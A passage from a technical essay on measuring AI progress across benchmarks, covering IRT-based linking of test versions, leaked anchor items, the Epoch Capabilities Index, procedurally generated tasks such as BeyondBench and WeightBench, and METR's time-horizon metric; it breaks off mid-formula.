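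The probabilities a model assigns to answer options could in principle separate two models that both answer every question correctly, although the more confident model is not necessarily the more able one. These probabilities are hardest to get for the most capable models, because some companies do not reveal them and reasoning models work through a problem before answering, which leaves no direct probability for each option. Asking a reasoning model the same question many times gives a success rate instead. This makes that model's results less noisy but does not add another test-taker for calibration.

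## Keeping one scale while the tests are replaced

Every benchmark eventually needs harder items, and then a full replacement. Tracking progress across the change requires converting scores on the new test to the old test's scale, which testing organizations call linking. They do this whenever they publish a new version of an exam, and their methods apply to AI benchmarks with few changes.

### Common items and common test-takers

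IRT leaves the zero point and the unit of the scale open, so two separate calibrations usually produce two different scales. If both tests measure the same ability, a straight line connects them:

θ_old = A · θ_new + B

Difficulties convert in the same way, while discriminations change by the opposite factor, 1/A.

Finding A and B requires the two tests to have something in common. In a common-item design, some items, called anchors, appear in both tests. The two groups of test-takers can differ in ability, because their scores on the anchors reveal the difference. In a common-person design, the same people take both tests and serve as the anchors.

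The simplest way to calculate the line is the mean/sigma method. It chooses A and B so that the anchors have the same mean and standard deviation (SD) on both scales:

A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A · mean(b_new)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.4, −0.2 and 1.0 on the new one. The new values are 1.2 times as spread out, so A is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The means are 0 and −0.2, which makes B 0.17. The link is

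old = 0.83 × new + 0.17

and a model with an ability of 2 on the new scale has an ability of 1.83 on the old one.

Three anchors are far too few in practice, because their difficulties are only estimates. With 30 models, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 0.29, as calculated earlier, so the difference between two such calibrations has a standard error of about 0.41. If the errors are independent, averaging over three anchors reduces this to 0.24, and averaging over 30 reduces it to 0.07.

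The common-person design has a weakness with people, because they learn from the first test, get tired, or grow up before taking the second. A saved copy of a language model, however, will not change between tests, even if they are ten years apart.

### One leaked anchor

Linking assumes that the anchors are as hard as they used to be, but often they aren't. A topic may enter the school curriculum or drop out of it, and a question about current events becomes dated. Psychometricians call such changes in difficulty item parameter drift. Leaks cause particularly harmful drift because they always make items easier.

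Suppose the hardest of the three anchors has leaked, and its difficulty on the new scale comes out as 0.0 instead of 1.0. The new difficulties are then less spread out than they should be, so the formula stretches the scale. The table shows the effect of this leak with three anchors and with 30 (ten at each of the three difficulties).

| Anchors | Link | New ability of 0 becomes | New ability of 2 becomes |
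|---|---|---|---|
| 3, none leaked | 0.83 × new + 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 3, one leaked | 1.32 × new + 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| 30, one leaked | 0.85 × new + 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.91 |

With three anchors, the leak adds 1.5 units to a strong model's estimated ability, even if that model never saw the leaked item. The error is largest at the top of the scale, where people look for progress.

The usual check is to convert each anchor's new difficulty to the old scale and compare it with the original value. With 30 anchors, this works well. The leaked item comes out 0.80 too easy and none of the others is off by more than 0.06, so the testers can drop the leaked item and recalculate. With three anchors, the check flags the wrong item. The leaked anchor is off by 0.30, but the sound one in the middle is off by 0.44, because the leak has distorted the conversion itself.

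As with a fully leaked benchmark, this check doesn't help if all the anchors become easier by the same amount, because their relative difficulties don't change.

Errors also build up as each version of a test is linked to the next. If each link has a random error of 0.1, ten links have a total error of about 0.3. If the errors all go in the same direction, as they do when test questions leak, the total is 1.0.

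### Half a century of NAEP

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which NCES runs, has tested samples of US students since 1969. Its long-term trend tests have tracked reading since 1971 and math since 1973, and they reuse many questions from one round to the next. In math, 9-year-olds averaged 219 in 1973, 241 in 2020 and 234 in 2022, on a scale from 0 to 500. People take a seven-point drop seriously because the scale has stayed consistent for so long.

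This went wrong once, in 1986, when reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so sharply in two years that few experts believed the results. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated and traced much of the drop to changes that had looked harmless. Students had answered the same questions, but in different booklets, in a different order and under different time limits. Beaton later advised keeping the measure the same when measuring change.

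NAEP has since changed its measure more carefully. When NCES modernized the long-term trend tests in 2004, it gave the old and new versions to separate random samples of students in the same year. The two samples should have equal average ability, so any difference in their scores comes from the tests.

This is encouraging evidence that linking can keep a scale stable for decades, but linking is easier for NAEP than for an AI benchmark. The 9-year-olds of 2022 were similar enough to those of 1973 that the same anchors suit both. AI models improve so fast that an anchor of medium difficulty for one year's best models may be trivial for the best models two years later. Changes like the ones in 1986 are also routine in AI testing, where a new prompt, a bigger token budget or a better scaffold can raise scores on identical items.

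### Averages of incomplete results

If models take different tests, averaging their benchmark scores without linking the tests can give a misleading ranking, because a weak model can outscore a strong one just by taking easier items.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated the problem in four settings and compared the resulting rankings with the true ones.

| Simulated setting | Share of results available | Range of difficulty | Rank correlation, averages | Rank correlation, IRT |
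|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The correlation was 0.809, but with only eight security products, the second-best was ranked fifth, and the third-best was ranked first because its tests were easier. In a wider set of 150 conditions, with up to 70% of the results missing, the correlation for item response theory (IRT) never fell below 0.993.

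The simulation is convincing about averages but less so about IRT, because Kang used the same two-parameter model to generate the answers and to analyze them, and gave each system hundreds of trials on each task it took. The missing results were also far from random. In three of the settings, a mediocre system took only easy tests and an excellent one took mostly or only hard tests. That is a harsh test for averages but a plausible one, since old models rarely take the newest benchmarks and new models often skip the oldest.

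### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks by treating each as if it were a single large item. Their formula is the two-parameter model again, except that it predicts a model's score on a benchmark instead of the chance of one right answer:

score = logistic(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

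This is a common-person design, because models that have taken several benchmarks connect them. A single fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, so there is no chain of separate links. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models, leaving out any model with three or fewer scores. A complete table would hold 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing, a larger share than in any of Kang's simulations.

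Setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

With one number per model, the formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers used these same scores to estimate the parameters, so the figures would probably be lower for new results. Some of the errors follow a pattern. For example, Claude models tended to do better than predicted on coding and worse on a visual geography test, as one would expect if models have more than one ability.

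A stricter check compared the capability scores with data that wasn't used to fit them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of this horizon, using about 60% of the models with both figures, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is good support for combining benchmarks, although the two measures would correlate to some extent anyway because both rise with almost every new generation of models.

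A linked scale should also show whether progress is speeding up. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where the pace had not changed. In the real data, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, just short of the doubling the researchers had set as their threshold.

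### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

Ho and colleagues think that the fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which seemed much too hard for any existing model. Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, where the curve is almost flat. Such scores rule out a low difficulty but are compatible with a wide range of high ones.

Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.2 and 2.6 score 2% and 4% on a new 50-item test. The curve through these two points has a slope of 1.8 and reaches 50% at a capability of 4.4, which is the test's estimated difficulty. If the better model had solved one more item and scored 6%, the slope would be 2.9 and the estimated difficulty only 3.6. The difference of 0.8 from one item equals about a year and a half of progress at 0.55 a year.

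A forecast based on the scale may put a benchmark three years away when it is only eighteen months away, and nobody can tell until some models reach the steep part of the benchmark's curve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of the same idea. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 fix its scale.

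In the fall of 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the formula is still the logistic curve above. The fit now produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and a model's ECI is the mean of its range. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If the expected score is μ, actual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of

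2s · √(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise level, equal to the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The new method can also compare two models directly. It gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

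Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when that model's results haven't changed, because the fit covers all the data at once. The table compares values from an early version of the index, which had 147 models, with those from September 2026. It shows some of the models that the early version listed in only one setting.

| Model | Early version | September 2026 | 90% interval |
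|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 138.0 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |

Most of the values moved by a point or two, which is small compared with the 14 points a year that the best models have been gaining. The exception is Kimi K2, which gained almost six points and overtook both GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Its later value may well be better because of additional results, but anyone who cited the early ranking had the order of these models wrong.

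Recent top scores have shifted too. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166, three points below its November score, when Lee described its results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. New benchmark results and the change of method could both have contributed, though the latter moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

Because two models fix the scale, a change in the estimated gap between them can shift other models' scores, and the shift is larger for models further from those two. If new data reduced the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%, the index would stretch the scale to keep them 20 points apart, and a model at 174 would rise to about 176 even though the model itself hadn't changed.

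No point on the scale marks a particular level of usefulness, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Is the index saturation-proof?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists "saturation-proof" as a feature, because the index allows comparisons even as individual benchmarks saturate. One saturated benchmark does little harm, but the comparisons remain valid only under two conditions, and the logistic formula guarantees neither.

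One requirement for keeping a single scale is overlap, meaning that some models take both old and new benchmarks. Suppose a group of new models takes only new benchmarks, and no older model has taken any of them. Adding 10 points to every capability and difficulty in the new group would leave all the predicted scores the same, so we can't use the scores to place the group on the old scale. The same problem arises with a single model and a single new benchmark. If the model scores 50%, its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, but both could be 160 or both could be 190.

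Two tests may be only weakly linked even when the same models have taken both. In the early data, five models had results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. They scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K was almost too easy for them and OTIS Mock AIME far too hard, so the index depends on other benchmarks to cover the range between the two.

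The other condition is headroom. From the noise formula above, the information that a benchmark provides about a model's capability is roughly

α²μ(1 − μ) / (4s²)

This is the Fisher information of an ordinary item divided by 4s², so it also approaches zero as the score approaches 100%. The next table applies it to ten identical benchmarks with a difficulty of 150, a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1. The last column adds one benchmark of difficulty 190. We assume all benchmark parameters are known.

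| Model's ECI | Expected score on the ten | Standard error, ten benchmarks | Standard error with the harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 174 | 92% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 190 | 98% | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 99% | 7.8 | 3.9 |

One benchmark that is still hard for the strongest models can provide most of the information needed to rank them, but the ranking then depends on a single test, and errors in its answer key or leaked questions can distort it.

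Epoch AI limits this problem by giving a model an ECI only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model at 174 would get no ECI from the ten easy benchmarks alone, or from those ten plus the harder one. So if every benchmark in the collection saturated, the best models would drop out of the index instead of clustering at its maximum.

The stock of useful benchmarks does shrink as models improve. Two of Epoch AI's examples, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks), both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. By the formula, a model passes 90% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of about 156 and on WeirdML at about 173, so neither would count toward the four for a model at 174.

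Scores at the top of the scale have also become more uncertain. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3, which scores 147, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162. Part of the increase comes from distance from GPT-5, whose score is fixed by definition, and some probably comes from a shortage of benchmarks that are hard enough.

The index has no maximum score, but it can still saturate. Extending it requires people to keep adding hard benchmarks and to test enough models on both the new benchmarks and the old ones.

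Contamination also distorts the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which leads the index to overestimate their models. It runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps against developers who publish only their best scores but not against leaked items. If a benchmark leaks after older models have been tested on it, newer models look more capable than they are, as with the leaked anchor above.

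The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Fitting individual items would avoid this, but for many benchmarks only total scores are public.

### When a new version stretches the scale

A benchmark can keep its name and still change its scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record that people use to forecast AI progress, and checked two cases where a new test had followed an old one. The method was to take the models with results on both tests and fit a line:

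g(new score) = A + β · g(old score)

Here g is a transformation such as the logarithm. If the slope β is 1, the new test only shifts all the scores by the same amount on the transformed scale. Any other slope stretches or compresses the differences between models.

METR released version 1.1 of its time horizon test in 2026, and seven models have results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275.

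At a slope of 1.206, if one model's time horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A 16-fold difference becomes a 28-fold difference. For the same models, a time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one. Anyone who joined old and new results into a single curve could mistake part of this difference in scale for faster progress.

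The evidence for a stretch is moderate, because the interval only just excludes 1 and comes from seven models. Costa's regression wrongly treats the old scores as exact, but random errors in those scores would normally make the slope look smaller.

The second case is MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with six models in common. The slope depends heavily on the transformation:

| Transformation | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
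|---|---|
| Logit, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.976 |
| Probit (from the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| None (percentage scores) | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

The reason is that scores are compressed near the ceiling. Going from 80% to 90% is a gain of 0.81 on the logit scale, the same as going from 50% to 69%. A harder test moves the same models' scores toward the middle, where an equal gain in ability adds more percentage points. Unlike the other two, the logit and the probit allow for this, which is a good reason to prefer them here. Costa cautions that being suited to scores with a floor and a ceiling doesn't make either of them uniquely correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and greater demands on reasoning, so even a slope of exactly 1 would not prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

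A slope close to 1 also gives little reassurance with so few models. The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that a comparison of six or seven models has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if the slope is off by about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 models in common for the MMLU pair and 31 for the METR pair, assuming the same noise and the same spread of scores.

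The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the models' old scores and to the square root of the number of models, so doubling the spread reduces the error as much as testing four times as many models. Costa therefore recommends anchor panels, which are groups of models or items that the developers of a new version choose in advance to cover the old score range and several model families.

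Models with downloadable weights are the natural choice for such a panel, since anyone can keep a copy and retest it, whereas companies eventually withdraw closed models. The METR record is poorly suited to this because, in Costa's sample, all 26 models with a time horizon are closed and none of the 35 open-weight models has one.

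## Tasks generated by program, with adjustable difficulty

In procedural generation, a program writes new test items much faster than people can. Because the items are new, memorized answers should not help a model, and evaluators can raise a difficulty setting as models improve.

Program-generated tests are older than today's language models. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program builds at random. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which an agent learns to play on 200 or 500 levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the agent's skill applies only to the levels it practiced on.

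### How a generator works

The simplest generator is a template with blanks. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used templates made from 100 GSM8K math problems, each filled in 50 times. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about a cook who peels shrimps at a fixed rate and then sautés them in batches. The program draws four numbers from fixed ranges and keeps them only if the total number of shrimps divides evenly into minutes of peeling and into batches. By my count, 2,096 of the 20,160 possible combinations pass.

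That template has no difficulty setting. A puzzle about remainders does: find the whole number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. (It is 23.) A generator for such puzzles could work as follows:

1. Read the difficulty setting k, which is the number of divisors.
2. Start a random number generator from a seed, which is just a number. The same code with the same seed always produces the same puzzles.
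3. Draw k different primes from the ten between 3 and 31, and multiply them to get M.
4. Draw the answer x from the numbers 0 to M − 1, and calculate its remainders.
5. Insert the primes and remainders into a question template, and save x for the checker.

The program draws the answer first, so it never has to solve the puzzle. The puzzle must also have only one right answer, and it does. Suppose x and y both leave the required remainders. Their difference is then divisible by each of the primes, and therefore by M. Both numbers lie between 0 and M − 1, so they differ by less than M and must be equal.

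Each choice of primes gives M puzzles, one per possible answer. Adding these up over all choices gives the second column of the table. The last column assumes that every puzzle is equally likely to appear in training.

| Divisors | Distinct puzzles | Largest possible answer | Share covered by a million random training puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,805 | 898 | practically all |
| 4 | 10.2 million | 392,862 | 9% |
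| 6 | 1.7 billion | 86.8 million | 0.06% |

The easiest setting has so few puzzles that a model could memorize them all.

Most puzzles have no such simple proof of uniqueness, but a solver program can check for it by finding one solution, ruling it out and searching for another. If a puzzle has many right answers, the checker has to accept all of them, for example by replaying a model's moves and testing each against the rules.

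### BeyondBench

In *BEYONDBENCH*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built 44 generated tasks and tested 101 language models on them. The easy suite has 29 tasks, such as adding, sorting or counting the numbers in a list. The medium suite has five families of number sequences to continue. The hard suite has ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, graph coloring and cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum. Solver programs either confirm that a puzzle has only one solution or list all its solutions.

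| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with tools) | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Within a task, accuracy often dropped suddenly, for example from 80–90% on 4×4 Sudoku grids to under 10% on 9×9 grids.

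GPT-5 leads the table because it had tools, including a calculator, web search and the ability to run code. Without tools, it scored 50.3% on the hard suite and GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.6%. With all tools, both scored between 71% and 72%.

Srivastava and colleagues also bound the chance of contamination. If a task has P equally likely instances and the training data contains C of them, the chance that a new instance is among them is at most C/P. They put P above 10¹⁵ and C below 10¹², which makes the chance less than 0.1%.

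Some tasks seem to have far fewer instances than that. Their Tower of Hanoi generator varies the number of disks from 3 to 12, the starting position and the labels of the three pegs. If each label is a single letter, this gives about 12 billion puzzles, not the 10¹⁸ they state. Exact repeats should still be rare, because no training set is likely to contain billions of Hanoi puzzles by accident.

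The more serious gap is that the bound assumes a fresh random draw, but all the evaluations used seed 42. Because the code is public, anyone can regenerate those exact puzzles and train on them, as they could with a published fixed test. Choosing a new seed after the models are released easily fixes this.

The answers to the hard suite probably weren't available online, since web search raised GPT-5's score by less than 2 points there, compared with 16 points on MATH-500.

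### Training on the generator

A new seed makes memorized answers useless, but it doesn't stop developers from running the generator themselves and training on what it produces. Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 66,000 problems from seed 123, and its overall score on problems from seed 42 rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size, scored 53.4% without this training. The smaller model gained 28 points on the easy suite, 38 on the medium and 12 on the hard.

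They count this as genuine learning of algorithms, and memorized answers can't explain it. But the smaller model may only have practiced these 44 tasks, so a comparison of the two models would make it look better at reasoning than it may be. It therefore matters a lot whether the practice helps with other tasks.

The evidence is mixed on whether training on generated tasks improves scores on other tests. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced over 100 task generators for reinforcement learning, in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the right ones. Training on the math generators raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.1 points on MATH, and both models gained half a point on GSM8K, but these three smaller gains could be chance. In *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models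 on visual tasks, training on varied categories of puzzle transferred best. Training on geometry transferred least and lowered some other scores.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) found a much sharper limit. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work out which inputs to a small program would produce a given string of digits. Its accuracy was about 90% on new programs of the same kind, and stayed above 80% when it had to find more inputs per puzzle. When the programs also changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6%.

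The model usually worked backward through the program on the familiar kind of puzzle, but on the harder variations it often guessed whole strings until it ran out of tokens. Adding training puzzles with exactly one solution restored much of the working backward and improved accuracy. A high score at one generator setting can therefore be a poor guide to performance at a nearby setting that the model did not train on.

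This problem is likely to grow, because developers now build generators for training. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 generators for visual reasoning, and in *ReSyn* (2026) language models write the generators and checkers. Testing a model on a kind of task absent from its training protects better than using a fresh seed, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

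Raising a setting makes a task bigger, but not always harder. A dispute in 2025 was largely about this difference. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks, 255 for 8 and 4,095 for 12.

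Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle, which for Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, though they had not reached their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had mostly measured output limits and the accumulation of small errors. Hanoi solutions take about 10 tokens per move, so 13 disks need more than the 64,000 tokens that the models could write. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish 255 moves without a mistake in 77% of attempts, but 4,095 moves in only 2%. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

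He also found that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models got a zero for failing to find one.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks from a revised version, but defended their main result. They point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any token limit. This is a strong reply, and it also counts against the idea that small errors accumulate at a constant rate. With one error every 40 moves, a model would have only a 46% chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed them almost every time.

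Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out answer length as the cause of failure, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

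The failures on Tower of Hanoi were real for the models of the time, but puzzle size was a poor measure of difficulty, and in River Crossing it barely tracked difficulty at all.

To avoid requiring impossibly long answers, BeyondBench shrinks a puzzle until the estimated length of its answer fits within 85% of the model's output limit. This is fair to each model, but models with different limits may get puzzles of different sizes, which makes their scores harder to compare.

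### Hidden changes in difficulty

A generator can also change the difficulty of a task unintentionally. *GSM-Symbolic* found that 25 models did worse on generated variants than on the original problems, and took this as a sign that they lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight.

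Items from the same template can also differ a lot in difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the variants that were hardest for a model, and these lowered scores up to five times as much as random variants did. Stronger models seem less sensitive to such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 source problems in several ways, and only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when distracting text was added.

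### WeightBench and exponential difficulty

Raising a test's ceiling requires increasing the difficulty of its items, not just generating new ones at the same difficulty. This may be why Akhtar and colleagues found that templated benchmarks saturate no more slowly than others.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, make it go up exponentially. Their 42 tasks test whether a language model can read, repair or write the weights of another neural network directly, without training it. The size of a task at level L is

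v(L) = v₀ · gᴸ

where v₀ is the starting size and g is the growth per level. In one task, the model has to find neurons that can never become active. The network has 3 hidden layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2, so v₀ is 1 and g is 3. Ten levels at that rate would reach 59,049 layers. But the task currently stops at 24 layers, and level 3 would already need 27.

For each seed, the generator also rearranges the network's internals without changing what it computes, so memorized positions of particular weights are no help.

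The test is far from saturated. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.568 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.546 on the 38 tasks that both took. The Claude models did no better than chance at distinguishing impossible repairs from difficult but possible ones. However, every run used the default difficulty level and seed 0, and nobody has yet shown whether higher levels are harder for models, or by how much.

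### Checking a difficulty setting

To check that higher levels are harder, evaluators can run several models at every level, with many seeds, and see whether success rates fall. In BeyondBench's cryptarithmetic task, GPT-OSS's success rate instead rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Even with only 100 puzzles at each length, this rise would be 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. Longer words may give the solver more clues.

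The size of the steps between levels also matters. Suppose a model solves 88% of items at level 1, 86% at level 2 and 12% at level 3. In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty is the model's ability minus ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The first step therefore adds 0.2 units of difficulty and the second adds 3.8, so levels 1 and 2 are almost equally difficult. If the results of a model with a different ability give very different steps, the levels don't form a single scale.

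Labels like "easy" and "hard" also vary in meaning across tasks. In Stojanovski and colleagues' tests, o3-mini's score fell 72 points on code between the easy and hard settings, but only 26 on algorithms.

Another check is to keep the difficulty level fixed and change the token limit or the answer format. If success rises sharply when the model may write a program instead of a list of moves, the difficulty setting was at least partly measuring answer length. This problem affects the remainder puzzles less, because their answers have at most eight digits even with six divisors.

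### Items written by language models

Programs with exact rules can generate puzzles and arithmetic problems, but not questions on most of the subjects people study. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Its system, FLAME, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them.

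The writer first works out a chain of steps, each applying an idea from the chapter, and then writes a question whose solution follows that chain. The checker only has to verify the steps, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. The system sends faulty questions back for repair and discards those that keep failing.

This produced 1,854 questions for $515, or about 28 cents each. Experts checked a random sample of 202 and found three wrong answers, all among the 100 machine learning questions. Islam and colleagues compare this with error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The result is encouraging, but three errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 5%. Checking the questions cost far more than writing them, since experts spent 118 hours on this sample and a smaller sample of questions that strong models had missed.

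The difficulty setting here is just an instruction to the writer. The easy and medium questions hardly separated the models, so the researchers kept only the hard ones. The best model still missed 28% of those in machine learning and 50% in personal finance.

In FLAME's contamination test, models had to guess a wrong answer option that had been hidden from them. They succeeded much less often than on three older benchmarks, as expected with new questions. But like Truong and colleagues' question generator, FLAME is least reliable for the hardest questions, because the quality of those questions depends on the models that write and check them.

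### Keeping results comparable

Tests generated by fixed code can be compared in a way that hand-written tests cannot. Miller assumes that a test's items are a random draw from a larger pool, which is literally true of generated tests. Two 1,000-item tests from the same code and difficulty setting have the same expected score for a given model. If the model solves half the items, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 2.2 percentage points.

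Giving all models the same seeds reduces this noise because it allows the item-by-item comparison that Miller recommends. To compare models across years, testers can draw new seeds each time and also run saved copies of older models on the new items.

All of this depends on keeping the puzzle rules, the ranges of numbers, the software that draws them, the prompt wording, the checker and the token limit the same. Changing any of these can shift the difficulty, as the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* did. If the top setting becomes too easy for the strongest models, adding a new level is safer than redefining an old one, because earlier scores then keep their meaning.

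## Difficulty measured by human working time or by description length

Item response theory cannot place an item on its scale until some model solves it. Tests of the strongest models need unsolved items, so it would help to measure their difficulty another way. METR uses the time people need to complete a task. A 2026 test called C-test ONE uses the length of the shortest hint that lets a small language model solve the item.

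### The time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

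In a sensitivity analysis from March 2026, METR gives the formula for the chance of success:

p = logistic(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula in terms of odds is

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When β = 1, this is Rasch's original formula, with the horizon as proficiency and human time as difficulty. METR estimates β separately for each AI model, whereas the discrimination parameter in IRT is a property of the item.

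When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, which gives

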